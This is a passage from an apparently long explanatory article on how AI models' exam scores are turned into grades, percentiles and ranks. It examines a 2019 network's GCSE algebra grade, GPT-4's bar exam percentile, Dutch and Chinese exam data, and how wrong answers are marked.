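Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the score on item i, ξ is the candidate's level of the trait, λᵢ is how strongly the item reflects the trait, αᵢ is a constant for the item, and εᵢ is noise. A test is invariant for a group g if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

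for every level y, where F is the distribution of scores. Put simply, candidates with the same level of the trait should have the same chances on each item, whichever group they belong to. On a maths paper, a student and a network that were equally good at algebra would have to be equally likely to get a given factorisation right. If they were not, 14 out of 40 could stand for different amounts of algebra in each.

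The worked example in the paper is a personality questionnaire, where the condition plausibly fails. It may still hold for a maths exam, where the answers are right or wrong and the skill is much narrower. But anyone who reads a model's grade as if a student had earned it is relying on an assumption that needs checking.

Sühr and colleagues also answer the objection that tests of this kind have driven progress in AI, whatever they measure. They agree that a shared set of questions is useful for ranking models, and that rankings often stay the same when researchers replace the questions with similar ones. But the scores can change a good deal, and the rankings are stable only for models that learned from the same data. This stability can't be assumed when comparing a model with a group of students, because they did not learn from the same data.

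### Keeping the questions and replacing the grade

The third view is that much of this criticism is right, but that it describes a measurement problem test designers already know how to handle. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023), which the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo co-wrote, recommends the methods that testing specialists use for people. Designers should first define the ability they want to measure, then write questions that reflect it and little else. Instead of adding up correct answers, they can use item response theory, a family of statistical models that account for how hard each question is.

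The subtitle of *Position* (2023), "AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans", is nearly the reverse of Sühr and colleagues'. In the paper's simplified example, a system that fails an item of difficulty 0.8 but solves one of difficulty 0.6 probably has an ability between the two. The paper also discusses which result to believe if a medical AI system scores 20% on one test and 99% on another. Exam designers place such results on one scale by putting some of the same items in both tests or giving both tests to some of the same people.

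The most developed version of this approach comes from a large group that includes Hernández-Orallo and researchers at the Educational Testing Service in the United States. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) opens by criticising average scores. The model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a set of questions from an American maths competition, but that average doesn't show whether the model would solve a particular question, even one known to be very easy or very hard.

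They therefore rated the questions as well as the models. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences, and how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on these scales, and they ran 15 language models on the same questions. To check whether the ratings made sense to people, they had five human raters score a sample and agree on a level for each question. These levels correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.86 on average.

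For each scale, the researchers then plotted how often a model succeeded at each level of demand and fitted a curve. In its simplest form, the curve is

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(s(d − a)))

where d is the demand of the question, s is how steeply success falls off, and a is the model's ability. When d equals a, the model has an even chance. Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, got 62% of the questions right in which knowledge of natural sciences was the main demand, and its ability on that scale came out at 4.3. If the researchers had filled the test with copies of the hardest questions, the percentage would have fallen below 40%, but the ability would still have been 4.3.

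This directly addresses one weakness of the 2019 test, where the score depended on which 40 questions the researchers chose. An ability estimated this way should stay roughly the same whether the questions are easier or harder. The method also separates kinds of difficulty that a raw total mixes together. For example, ten simple additions that earn a mark only if all ten are right are harder than one addition, but they don't require better reasoning about quantities.

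Zhou and colleagues found that questions from the GRE and GMAT, two graduate admissions exams, had low demand ratings on all of the scales. A perfect score on them would therefore be little evidence of how a model handles harder questions.

Sühr and colleagues object that many of these scales have names taken from human psychology, and "reasoning" may not be the same thing in a person and a language model. Zhou and colleagues dropped some human concepts, such as working memory, because they are of little use for describing machines. For the remaining concepts, the *ADELE technical blog* suggests that all cognitive tasks draw on a moderate number of basic capabilities, which people, animals and machines may have to different degrees. This is a premise of the method rather than a finding.

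Their evidence for the scales is that they predict results. Using only the demand ratings and a model's past successes and failures, the researchers could predict whether the model would answer a new question correctly. On unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, their predictions beat those of more complex methods that used the question's text. A scale that predicts well probably captures something real about the model, but its label could still be misleading. A language model also assigned most of the ratings.

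Researchers also disagree about item response theory. Zhou and colleagues avoid using it to estimate abilities because its results depend on which other models are in the sample. This causes few problems with students, whose population changes slowly from year to year, but the available AI models change within months. Their own method uses only one model's results at a time, so it meets Sühr and colleagues' requirement that any future science of AI testing work without a fixed population of models. Both groups would give up the grade, but Zhou and colleagues think that existing questions, including those written for people, can still be used.

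### Where the views part

The three views differ on four questions. Should a tester convert a model's score into a grade or percentile, and if so, how? How many marks should a wrong or incomplete answer get? Do results on published exam papers hold for exams the model has never seen? Do models fail on the same questions as students?

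## Converting a model's score into a grade

Saxton and colleagues converted 14 correct answers out of 40 to a grade of E without showing how. The table of grade boundaries they cite gives a different grade, and so do Pearson's other maths tables from around the same time.

### Looking for the E

Edexcel's *GCSE Unit Uniform Mark Grade Boundaries* (2012), the cited table, lists uniform marks, not raw marks, for the November 2012 sitting of the modular courses. On a Higher maths unit worth 120 uniform marks, a D started at 60 and an E at 54, which is 45% of the maximum. On a Foundation unit with the same maximum, an E started at 48 (40%) and an F at 36 (30%). Since 35% of 120 is 42, the network would have been ungraded on the Higher unit and would have received an F on the Foundation unit.

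Pearson graded the whole modular course out of 400 uniform marks, with one set of boundaries for both tiers. In its tables for March 2013, an E started at 160 and an F at 120. On this scale, 35% is 140 marks, which is also an F.

The network's 35%, however, was a plain share of correct answers, which is closer to a raw mark than to a uniform mark. Pearson's *GCSE Unit Grade Boundary Marks* (2012) lists the raw boundaries for the same November sitting. On all three Higher units of the modular Mathematics B course, 35% was a D.

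Pearson's linear exam had two papers worth 200 raw marks in total, so 35% is 70 marks. Edexcel's *GCSE Full Course (Linear Specification) Grade Boundary Marks* (2012) lists the June boundaries, and its November 2012 edition lists the November ones. On the Higher tier, 70 marks earned a C at both sittings and again in March 2013.

| Boundaries used | 35% of the maximum | Boundary below | Boundary above | Grade |
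|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform marks, Higher unit | 42 of 120 | none | E at 54 | U |
| Uniform marks, Foundation unit | 42 of 120 | F at 36 | E at 48 | F |
| Uniform marks, whole modular course | 140 of 400 | F at 120 | E at 160 | F |
| Raw marks, Higher unit 1, November 2012 | 21 of 60 | D at 18 | C at 27 | D |
| Raw marks, Higher unit 2, November 2012 | 21 of 60 | D at 16 | C at 25 | D |
| Raw marks, Higher unit 3, November 2012 | 28 of 80 | D at 24 | C at 35 | D |
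| Raw marks, linear Higher, June 2012 | 70 of 200 | C at 52 | B at 90 | C |
| Raw marks, linear Higher, November 2012 | 70 of 200 | C at 46 | B at 83 | C |
| Raw marks, linear Higher, March 2013 | 70 of 200 | C at 63 | B at 99 | C |

A score of 35% doesn't earn an E under the remaining maths boundaries either. Pearson offered two other modular courses, in the methods and the applications of mathematics. In November 2012, 35 marks out of 100 earned a C on all four of their Higher units, though 35 was the minimum for a C on one of them. On the linear Foundation papers, 70 marks earned an F at both 2012 sittings and a G in March 2013. Depending on the table, then, 35% is a C, a D, an F, a G or ungraded.

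The number of correct answers that corresponds to a given grade varies just as much with the choice of boundaries. On the June 2012 linear boundaries, an E corresponded to 13 to 25 marks out of 200, the equivalent of three to five correct answers out of 40. It corresponded to nine to 11 correct answers on the raw boundaries for the first Mathematics B unit, and to 18 or 19 on the uniform boundaries for the Higher units.

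The researchers may have noticed that 35% was below every boundary on the Higher tier and reported the lowest grade the tier offered. Or they may have used a different table or made a mistake. The paper contains no calculation that shows which of these happened.

### The source of the questions

The right grade boundaries depend on which exam the questions came from. Saxton and colleagues say only that their four exam papers were Higher tier papers from 2012 and 2013, but their appendix gives some clues. Its first six questions, which start with factorising x² + 7x, y² − 10y + 16 and 2t² + 5t + 2, match parts of items 14, 20 and 22 on the second linear Higher paper from November 2012.

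Pearson graded the linear exam on raw marks, so the table the researchers cite doesn't apply to these six questions. The linear boundaries for November 2012 apply instead, and under those 35% was a C.

The other 34 questions came from three more papers. If those were linear papers from the sittings in the table, a C is the proportional equivalent for all of them. If some were Mathematics B units, a D is the better match for those. A paper from June 2013 would have to be graded with that sitting's own boundaries, but they would have to be very unusual for the E to be correct. For 70 marks to earn an E, the boundary for a D would have to be above 70, and it was 26, 23 and 31 at the three sittings in the table.

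With the right kind of grade boundaries, the researchers' method gives the network a C. This is still not its correct grade, because the method has other problems that better boundaries can't fix.

### Questions and marks

Exam boards set grade boundaries in marks, but Saxton and colleagues counted the questions the network answered correctly. The percentage of marks would match the percentage of questions only if every question were worth the same, or if the network did equally well on questions worth many marks and questions worth few.

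The six questions on the November 2012 paper were worth 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 2 marks, a total of 13. A candidate who got two of the six right would have answered 33% of the questions correctly. If those two were the factorisations of x² + 7x and y² − 10y + 16, the candidate would earn three marks, or 23%. If they were the sum of two algebraic fractions and the longer of the two equations, the candidate would earn six marks, or 46%.

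The paper identifies only two of the 14 correct answers, so it's unclear whether this raised or lowered the 2019 score. Short questions are usually easier, so the network may well have earned a smaller share of the marks than of the questions. But students can earn method marks for an incomplete solution, while the researchers gave the network nothing for a wrong answer.

### Boundaries for a whole exam, scores from part of it

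Grade boundaries reflect how hard students found a complete set of papers, including the geometry, the statistics and the easy opening questions. When a tester drops some questions, the rest may be easier or harder than the full set, and the same percentage no longer corresponds to the same grade.

The six questions account for 13 of the 100 marks on their exam paper. Missing figures only partly explain why so few marks are covered. The paper also included a three-mark question on percentage decrease and a two-mark question on solving 3y − 2 > 5, but neither is among the 40. The researchers kept the question on factorising 2t² + 5t + 2 but left out its one-mark follow-up, which involved using the factors to explain a property of the expression. All six questions came from the second half of the paper, where questions tend to be harder.

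Pearson's data on individual items show how much such a choice can matter. The Foundation edition of *GCSE Mathematics (1MA1) Themed papers* covers algebra items from 2017 to 2019. Students with a grade 4 (roughly the old C) averaged 3.46 out of 5 (69%) on three items, two asking for a simple factorisation and one for a bracket to be multiplied out. On three other algebra items, which asked for a product of two brackets, the factors of x² + 4x + 3 and the solutions of x² + 5x − 24 = 0, students with the same grade averaged 1.97 out of 7 (28%).

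A tester who has dropped only a few items can work out how much they could change the result. Suppose a tester removes diagram questions worth 40 marks from a 240-mark GCSE Higher exam, and a model earns 120 of the remaining 200 marks. Scaling this up gives 144 out of 240, which was a grade 6 in June 2025. With no marks on the removed questions, the model would have 120 and a grade 5, one mark short of a 6, and with all 40 it would have 160 and a grade 7. The tester could therefore report a grade between 5 and 7, with 6 as the estimate if the model does about equally well on questions with and without diagrams.

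This calculation doesn't help with the 2019 test. The range would run from ungraded to A*, because 87 of the 100 marks are missing from the one paper that can be checked.

### Raw marks and uniform marks

Comparing a raw percentage with a uniform boundary is a separate mistake, and it made a large difference on the Higher tier, where the raw boundaries were low because the papers were hard. On the first Mathematics B unit in November 2012, an E required 13 of the 60 raw marks, or about 22%, while the uniform boundary for an E was 45%. Someone who looks up a raw 35% in the uniform table will wrongly conclude that the candidate failed to get an E.

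The correct route is to convert the raw marks for each unit first. Suppose a student earned 35% of the raw marks on all three Higher units in November 2012. On the first unit, 21 raw marks lie a third of the way from the D boundary at 18 to the C boundary at 27, and the corresponding uniform boundaries are 60 and 72. The conversion formula for uniform marks gives

60 + (21 − 18) ÷ (27 − 18) × (72 − 60) = 64

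The same calculation gives 67 uniform marks on the second unit and 86 on the third, for a total of 217 out of 400. A grade D covered totals from 200 to 239, so the student would have received a D with 35% of the raw marks and 54% of the uniform marks.

This mistake would usually make a model look worse than it was, because at the lower grades a uniform percentage was well above the corresponding raw percentage. At the top of the Foundation tier, it could make a model look better. A C on the first Foundation unit required 50 of 60 raw marks, or 83%, but only 60% of the uniform marks. Somebody who compared a raw 60% with the uniform boundary would award a C for a score that was worth an E.

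### How much could be luck

Forty questions are a small sample. Had the researchers picked 40 others of the same kind, the network would probably have got a few more or a few fewer right. A Wilson interval, a standard way of expressing this uncertainty for a proportion, has the limits

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.35 and n = 40, the limits are 22.1% and 50.5%.

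On the June 2012 linear boundaries, these limits correspond to 44 marks out of 200, which is a D, and 101 marks, which is a B. The grades are the same on the November 2012 and March 2013 boundaries. On the raw boundaries for the first Mathematics B unit, the interval runs from the very bottom of the E band to a C. So if that is the right kind of exam, an E is only just consistent with the data.

With four times as many questions and the same success rate, the interval would shrink to between 28% and 43%, which is entirely within the C grade on the June 2012 boundaries. A student's grade also involves some luck, but it is based on two full papers.

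The interval treats the 40 questions as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, but the researchers did not choose them at random. It also leaves out differences between networks. The Transformer always gives its most probable answer, so testing it again on the same questions would produce the same 14 correct answers, but a second Transformer trained from a different random start might get 12 or 16 right. A tester can measure this variation only by training and testing several networks.

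### Comparing the model with students on the same items

A better method replaces grade boundaries with students' marks on the items the model answered. Exam boards collect these data, and some are public. Pearson's booklet for teachers on the June 2022 Higher papers, for example, combines selected questions with mark schemes, real student answers and performance data for each question.

The method has five steps.

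1. Choose items for which there are average marks by grade, all from the same tier, and settle the choice before running the model.
2. Mark the model's answers by the examiners' mark scheme.
3. For each grade, add up the average marks of students with that grade on the chosen items.
4. See which of these totals the model's own total lies between.
5. Estimate how far the result could move with a different choice of items.

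In symbols, if m(i, g) is the average mark on item i of students who received grade g, the total for that grade is

T(g) = Σ m(i, g)

with the sum taken over the chosen items. The averages can simply be added, even though students who do well on one item tend to do well on others. Items from different years can also go together, provided that a grade 4 meant about the same standard in each year, which is what the boards aim for when they set boundaries.

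The table applies this to six items from the Foundation edition of the *Themed papers*. The averages are real.

| Item | Marks | Grade 5 | Grade 4 | Grade 3 | Grade 2 | Grade 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorise 3n + 12 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Expand a bracket to get 4e² + 8e | 2 | 1.77 | 1.51 | 1.18 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Factorise 9x² + 6x | 2 | 1.51 | 1.19 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
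| Expand two brackets to get x² − 4x − 45 | 2 | 1.57 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Factorise x² + 4x + 3 | 2 | 1.27 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Solve x² + 5x − 24 = 0 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Total | 12 | 7.89 | 5.43 | 3.53 | 1.79 | 0.62 |

Two invented models each get three of the six items right and earn nothing on the rest. Model A gets the first three right and earns five marks, about three quarters of the way from the grade 3 average to the grade 4 average. Model B gets the last three right and earns seven marks, which is between the averages for grades 4 and 5 and somewhat nearer to grade 5. A count of correct answers would give both models 50% and the same grade.

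Whole-exam boundaries would have given both models too low a grade. Model A's five marks out of 12 scale up to 100 out of 240, which was a grade 2 on the Foundation tier in June 2025 and June 2026. Model B's seven marks scale up to 140, a grade 3. The boundaries may have been somewhat different when these items were used, between 2017 and 2019, but most of the gap arises because the items are harder than the average Foundation question. Grade 4 students earned 45% of the marks on these six items, whereas in June 2025 they needed at least 60% on the whole exam.

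The booklet gives averages for 23 items worth 42 marks in total. Students with a grade 5 averaged 63% on these items, those with a grade 4 averaged 44% and those with a grade 3 averaged 28%. A model that scored 35% on them would be a little under halfway from grade 3 to grade 4, while 35% on a whole Foundation exam was a grade 2 in both 2025 and 2026. This suggests that if C students in 2012 also found algebra harder than the rest of their papers, DeepMind's network compared better with them on the 40 questions than the whole-exam boundaries imply. The averages can't be used to regrade the network, because it answered different questions from a different exam.

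### Pitfalls in the student data

The booklet's bottom row gives the total number of marks as 52, but ten of those marks are for items from mock and specimen papers that have no student averages. The grade 5 total of 26.32 should therefore be divided by 42, which gives 63%. Dividing it by 52 gives 51%, which would make a model look better than it should by comparison. Items without student data have to be left out of the model's score as well.

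The booklet also has a simplified mark scheme, written for students. It omits follow-through marks and marks for special cases, but examiners awarded both, so the averages include them. A tester who marks a model by the simplified scheme will be slightly stricter than the examiners were with the students.

Data from the two tiers are hard to combine. On the 9x² + 6x item, which appeared on both tiers in November 2019, students with a grade 3 averaged 0.81 on Foundation and 0.93 on Higher. Over 40 items, such small differences could add up to several marks. The Foundation data also stop at grade 5, the tier's highest grade. A model that earned 11 of the 12 marks in the example would be above the average for that grade, but measuring how far above would require Higher items.

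Six items are also far too few for a real test. The uncertainty in a model's total can be estimated from how much the gap between its marks and students' marks varies across items. Model A is ahead of the average grade 4 student on three items and behind on the other three, by between 0.24 and 1.13 marks. If the items are a random sample of similar ones, those differences imply a standard error of about 1.8 marks on its total. The averages for grade 3 and grade 4 are 1.9 marks apart, so the six items show only that Model A's grade is probably between 2 and 5.

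The method compares a model's mark with the average mark of students at each grade, but a grade equivalent, taken literally, is the typical grade of students who got the model's mark. The two can give different grades when the test is short. Suppose that many more students get a 4 than a 5. Then many of those with seven marks out of 12 will be grade 4 students who did better than usual on these items, and the most common grade among them could be a 4, even though seven is closer to the grade 5 average. An exam board with individual students' records could count the grades of everyone who scored seven. Outside researchers can't do this with published averages, and their only remedy is to use more items, which reduces the effect of luck on the students' marks and the model's.

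Regrading the 2019 network in this way would require its answer to each of the 40 questions, the number of marks each question was worth, and the average marks students earned on the same questions in 2012 and 2013. The paper provides none of these in full. Until they are available, "14 out of 40 on a selection of algebra questions" describes the result more accurately than any letter grade.

### What a reported grade should state

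Even a careful conversion can't show whether the same marks mean the same thing for a model as for a student. But readers can judge a grade equivalent much better if the report includes:

- the exam board, tier, sitting and papers;
- which items the tester left out, why, and how many marks they carried;
- the model's mark on each item, with the maximum, and who or what did the marking;
- the boundaries or student averages behind the grade, and whether they are in raw or uniform marks;
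- the calculation itself;
- the range of grades that a different choice of items could plausibly have produced.

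## Ranking a model against the students who sat the exam

Testers can do without grade boundaries if they rank a model directly against the people who took the exam. The usual measure is the percentile, which compares the model with a chosen reference group of people:

percentile = 100 × (number in the group who scored lower) ÷ (number in the group)

Tied scores make it harder to rank a model against students. OpenAI could only place GPT-4 somewhere between the 85th and 100th percentiles in AP Biology, because about 15% of candidates also got the top score of 5. Some researchers calculate a model's percentile by counting everyone who scored the same or lower. Compared with counting only lower scores, this makes little difference on an exam with many possible marks, but on a five-point scale it can raise the percentile by 15 points or more.

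The choice of reference group usually matters more. Adding weaker candidates to the group raises a model's percentile, even though the model's answers stay the same.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The clearest published test of such a claim concerns a professional exam rather than a school one. The Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, is scored out of 400 points, half for multiple-choice questions and half for essays. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reported a score of 297 for GPT-4, citing the law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito, who had helped test the model. OpenAI reported 298 and said this was around the top 10% of test-takers.

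Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, tried to find out where the percentile came from. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), he notes that the body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles and that OpenAI cited no source for this one. An early draft by Katz's group mentioned only a chart from a recent sitting. Martínez found that the chart for the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois, which was similar to the Uniform Bar Exam, put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile and would give about the reported result.

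Many of the people who take the exam in February failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. Repeaters do much worse. In February 2023, 35% of them passed, compared with 62% of first-time takers. On the Illinois charts, the median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

Martínez therefore compared the same score of 298 with three other groups:

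| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July figures come from another Illinois chart. No chart exists for the last two groups, so Martínez assumed that first-time scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. He took its centre, 287.6, from official averages and worked out its width from the pass rate in New York. Under this assumption, about 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark. Removing them from the group gives GPT-4's percentile among those who passed:

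(62 − 31) ÷ (100 − 31) = 45%

The paper's abstract gives 48th instead, which is the figure that its own table lists for a score of 300.

Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reported that Martínez thought the fairest comparison was with first-time test-takers, or with people who passed if the percentile was meant to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that the original researchers rejected his conclusion that GPT-4 belonged near the 68th percentile.

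His case against the February chart is strong, since few people who read "top 10% of test takers" will imagine a group made up mostly of people who have already failed. The 45th percentile needs careful interpretation because it compares GPT-4 only with people who passed the same exam, so a lawyer who only just passed would be close to the 0th percentile. GPT-4's improvement over the previous model, GPT-3.5, does not depend on the choice of group, since GPT-3.5 came no higher than the 2nd percentile in any of the four.

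The score itself was uncertain. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly, but he found that Katz's group had marked the essays without the official guidelines or trained bar examiners. He also found that the multiple-choice score varied with the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% right with a bare instruction to answer, placing it at the 70th percentile of July test-takers, and 79.5% right with detailed instructions and solved examples, placing it at the 95th.

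### A Dutch maths exam

School exams have an advantage over the bar exam for ranking a model against people, because some countries publish how many students got each mark. De Winter, Dodou and Eisma (2024), in *System 2 Thinking in OpenAI's o1-Preview Model*, used such data for Mathematics B, a Dutch school-leaving exam. They tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, and o1-preview, an early model that worked through a problem at length before answering. Both models are long out of date, but few studies show so clearly how to convert marks into percentiles.

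The 2023 exam had 19 questions worth 76 marks, and the 16,414 students who took it averaged 40.63. One of the researchers marked the models' answers using the official answer key. Both models took the 2023 exam twice, with the same prompts, and then the 2024 exam once.

| Exam | GPT-4o's mark | Students with that mark or lower | o1-preview's mark | Students with that mark or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
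| 2023, first attempt | 66 | 96.1% | 76 | 100% |
| 2023, second attempt | 62 | 93.0% | 74 | 99.7% |
| 2024 | 60 | 89.1% | 71 | 97.8% |

GPT-4o's two attempts at the 2023 exam differed only by chance, because the model picks its words partly at random. The second attempt was four marks lower, which raised the number of students ahead of it from about 640 to about 1,150. The first could have been reported as a top 4% result and the second as a top 7% result. The 2024 result measures something slightly different, because both the questions and the students had changed.

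The models and the students also didn't sit quite the same exam. Since o1-preview couldn't take images, de Winter and colleagues withheld the figures from both models, cut references to them and adjusted the wording of some questions. They regard the results as conservative, because the models had to picture how lines and points were arranged. This is plausible, but a description in words may also give a model information that a student has to read off the figure. The percentages show how many students got a given mark on the original exam, and nobody knows how students would have done on the text-only version.

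The reference group was strong. Mathematics B belongs to the most academic of the Dutch school streams, and only about 45% of students in that stream take it, mostly those who lean towards science and engineering. If none of the other 55% could have scored above 66, GPT-4o's first attempt would have been in the top 2% of the whole stream, compared with the top 4% of those who took the exam. The choice of reference group also affected GPT-4's rank, which fell when Martínez compared it with narrower groups.

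A rank also depends on how many attempts the model gets. When OpenAI announced o1, it reported results on the AIME, a 15-question maths contest for strong American high school students. The model averaged 11.1 correct answers when it answered each question once, 12.5 when it answered each question 64 times and gave its most common answer, and 13.9 when a scoring program chose among 1,000 answers to each question. OpenAI wrote that 13.9 would place the model among the top 500 students in the country, but those students had each handed in one set of answers, so the fair number for the comparison is 11.1.

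### Scores given as school years

Americans also use "grade equivalent" for a score expressed as a school year. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of 3.7, which stands for the performance expected of a third-grade student in the seventh month of the school year. People often misread these scores, even though they look easy to understand.

Central Rivers AEA (2017), an education agency in Iowa, explains that its scale converts the median raw score of each grade's students in spring to the grade's number followed by .8. A seventh-grader with the median score for seventh grade therefore gets 7.8. A seventh-grader who gets 8.4 has a raw score about equal to what a typical eighth-grader would earn on the same test in the fourth month of the school year.

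Readers tend to miss that a grade equivalent compares scores on the same test. Suppose a fourth-grade maths test has 40 marks, and the median spring scores on it are 28 for fourth-graders, 33 for fifth-graders, 35 for sixth-graders and 36 for seventh-graders. A fourth-grader who earns 36 marks gets a grade equivalent of 7.8, which means she did as well on fourth-grade maths as a typical seventh-grader would. If seventh-graders learn to solve equations but the test has none, you can't tell from her score whether she could solve one. She probably couldn't, because nobody has taught her how.

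In the same example, the step from 28 to 33 marks is worth one school year, and so is the step from 35 to 36. Older students have little left to gain on an easy test, so one careless slip near the top can lower a score by a year. Pearson's *Interpretation problems of age and grade equivalents* warns that such scores can't be added, subtracted or averaged, so a student at 7.8 in maths and 3.8 in reading is not "at 5.8 overall". A page from the State University of New York at Cortland quotes a 1990 textbook as saying that most educators and psychologists think nobody should use these scores at all.

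A high score on a fourth-grade test shows that a model can do fourth-grade work with few mistakes, not that it is "at seventh-grade level". A high score on a seventh-grade test is better evidence, but it still doesn't justify everything people mean by the phrase. Students learn a subject in roughly the same order, so a teacher can assume that a child who can do seventh-grade maths can also add and count. Models don't follow this order. Aristo, for example, did well on eighth-grade science but couldn't keep count of the objects in a short story.

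The grade level of a test is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do above or below that level. "Answered 109 of 119 multiple-choice questions from eighth-grade science exams" is more accurate than "has reached eighth-grade level" because it describes only what the researchers observed.

### Full marks

On the 2023 Dutch exam, 24 students got all 76 marks, and so did o1-preview on its first attempt. The exam can't show which of these 25 candidates was best, or whether any of them could have solved much harder problems. This loss of information at the top of the scale is called a ceiling effect.

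Even the lower limit can be weaker than it looks. De Winter and colleagues asked o1-preview three of the questions another 20 times each. It was right 12 times on one, 15 times on another and 14 times on the third. If those rates are typical and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting all three right in one sitting is

12/20 × 15/20 × 14/20 = 0.315

So even if o1-preview always got the other 16 questions right, it would get full marks less than a third of the time. Students can get lucky too, but unlike a model, they can't resit the same paper 20 times with no memory of it. Testers who report a perfect score should say how often the model repeats it.

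When a model has taken an exam only once, a standard calculation gives a rough limit. If it answers all n questions correctly, and its chance of success is the same on each, the data are consistent at the 95% level with any success rate above

0.05^(1/n)

This is 85% for 19 questions and 93% for 40. The model that correctly answered every question tested from South Korea's entrance exam had reached the same kind of ceiling, so even a more capable later model can't score higher on those questions.

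### What one mark is worth

Below the ceiling, the effect of a mark on a candidate's rank depends on how many people have similar scores. For the gaokao, China's university entrance exam, the provinces publish tables of how many candidates got each mark. *Henan Daily*'s *河南高考分数段统计表公布 452728人冲上本科线* (2026) explains that the province counts the candidates on each mark within a track (history or physics) and adds up the counts from the highest mark down. The running total gives a candidate's rank, which candidates with equal marks share. The newspaper considers rank a better guide to admission than the mark, because marks vary with the difficulty of the papers while the rank that a university requires is fairly stable. A claim that a model would have earned a place at a particular university therefore depends on the model's rank in a named province and track.

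The figures below are for the physics track in Jiangsu, an eastern province. The running totals come from Yang (2026), *关注！江苏省2026年普通高考逐分段统计表来了*. The last column is the difference between the totals in neighbouring rows, divided by the number of marks between them.

| Mark | Candidates with that mark or higher | Average places per mark, down to the next row |
|---|---|---|
| 680 | 464 | 131 |
| 660 | 3,077 | 315 |
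| 640 | 9,378 | 469 |
| 630 | 14,065 | 711 |
| 600 | 35,398 | 1,034 |
| 570 | 66,423 | 1,282 |
| 550 | 92,062 | 1,334 |
| 456 | 217,438 | – |

If a stricter essay marker took five marks off a model that scored 600, the model would fall roughly 5,000 places. Between 680 and 660, losing five marks would lower its rank by about 650 places on average. An exact rank in the tens of thousands is therefore more precise than the marking justifies. It would be more honest to report a range of ranks, calculated from a range of marks.

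A model's rank also depends on the track it is compared with. Sun (2026) reports in *今年广东高考普通类418611人上本科线* that 30,891 of Guangdong's 433,366 physics candidates (7.1%) scored 600 or more, compared with 3,367 of its 294,878 history candidates (1.1%). The two groups take partly different papers, so this doesn't show that the physics candidates were better students. But if a model scores 600 on both sets of papers, a tester can truthfully report that it placed in either the top 8% or the top 2%.

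Percentiles stop being useful at the very top, where there are few candidates. Guangdong's highest published band, which begins at about 699 marks, held 20 physics candidates in 2026, according to Nanfang Plus's *分数段来了！2026年广东高考41.86万人上线普通本科批次* (2026). The *Yangcheng Evening News*, a Guangdong newspaper, gave two models 708 marks on that year's physics track. Based on the public figures, a candidate with 708 marks could rank anywhere from first to 21st, a difference of about 0.005 percentage points.

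## What a wrong answer should earn

Grades and ranks are based on marks, so they depend on what a model gets for an answer that isn't fully right. Saxton and colleagues called their network's grade disappointing and pointed out that they had assumed no credit for plausible wrong attempts. Their example was the factorisation of y² − 10y + 16, for which the network wrote 1(y − 2)(y + 4). This suggests that an examiner might have given some credit, which can be checked against the original mark scheme.

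### The factorisation under the original mark scheme

To factorise y² − 10y + 16, a student looks for two numbers that multiply to 16 and add up to −10. These are −2 and −8, so the answer is (y − 2)(y − 8). Multiplying out the network's brackets gives

(y − 2)(y + 4) = y² + 4y − 2y − 8 = y² + 2y − 8

Only the y² term is right. The answer looks plausible because it has the right form and one correct bracket, but 2 and 4 don't multiply to 16, whatever their signs.

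The question was item 14(b) on the second linear Higher paper from November 2012, and it carried two marks. Under Edexcel's *Mark Scheme (Results) GCSE Mathematics (Linear) 1MA0 Higher (Calculator) Paper 2H* (2012), students earned a method mark for any answer of the form (y ± 8)(y ± 2), or for a half-finished factorisation such as y(y − 2) − 8(y − 2). They earned the accuracy mark only for the correct answer. Here is what several answers would have earned:

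| Answer | Multiplies out to | Marks out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (y − 2)(y − 8) | y² − 10y + 16 | 2 |
| (y + 2)(y + 8) | y² + 10y + 16 | 1 |
| (y − 2)(y + 8) | y² + 6y − 16 | 1 |
| (y − 2)(y + 4) | y² + 2y − 8 | 0 |
| (y − 4)(y − 4) | y² − 8y + 16 | 0 |

The network would have earned no marks. The method mark was for finding the right pair of numbers, so (y + 2)(y + 8) earned it even though both brackets were wrong. The network's answer had one correct bracket but the wrong pair of numbers. The researchers' strict marking therefore made no difference in their own example.

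### Method marks without any working

Some of the other 25 wrong answers may have deserved a mark. The network gave only final answers, and some questions allow a method mark for a wrong final answer without working, while others don't. Edexcel's *Mark Scheme (Results) GCSE Mathematics (2MB01) Higher 5MB2H (Non-Calculator) Paper 01* (2012), for a modular paper from that June, has examples of both.

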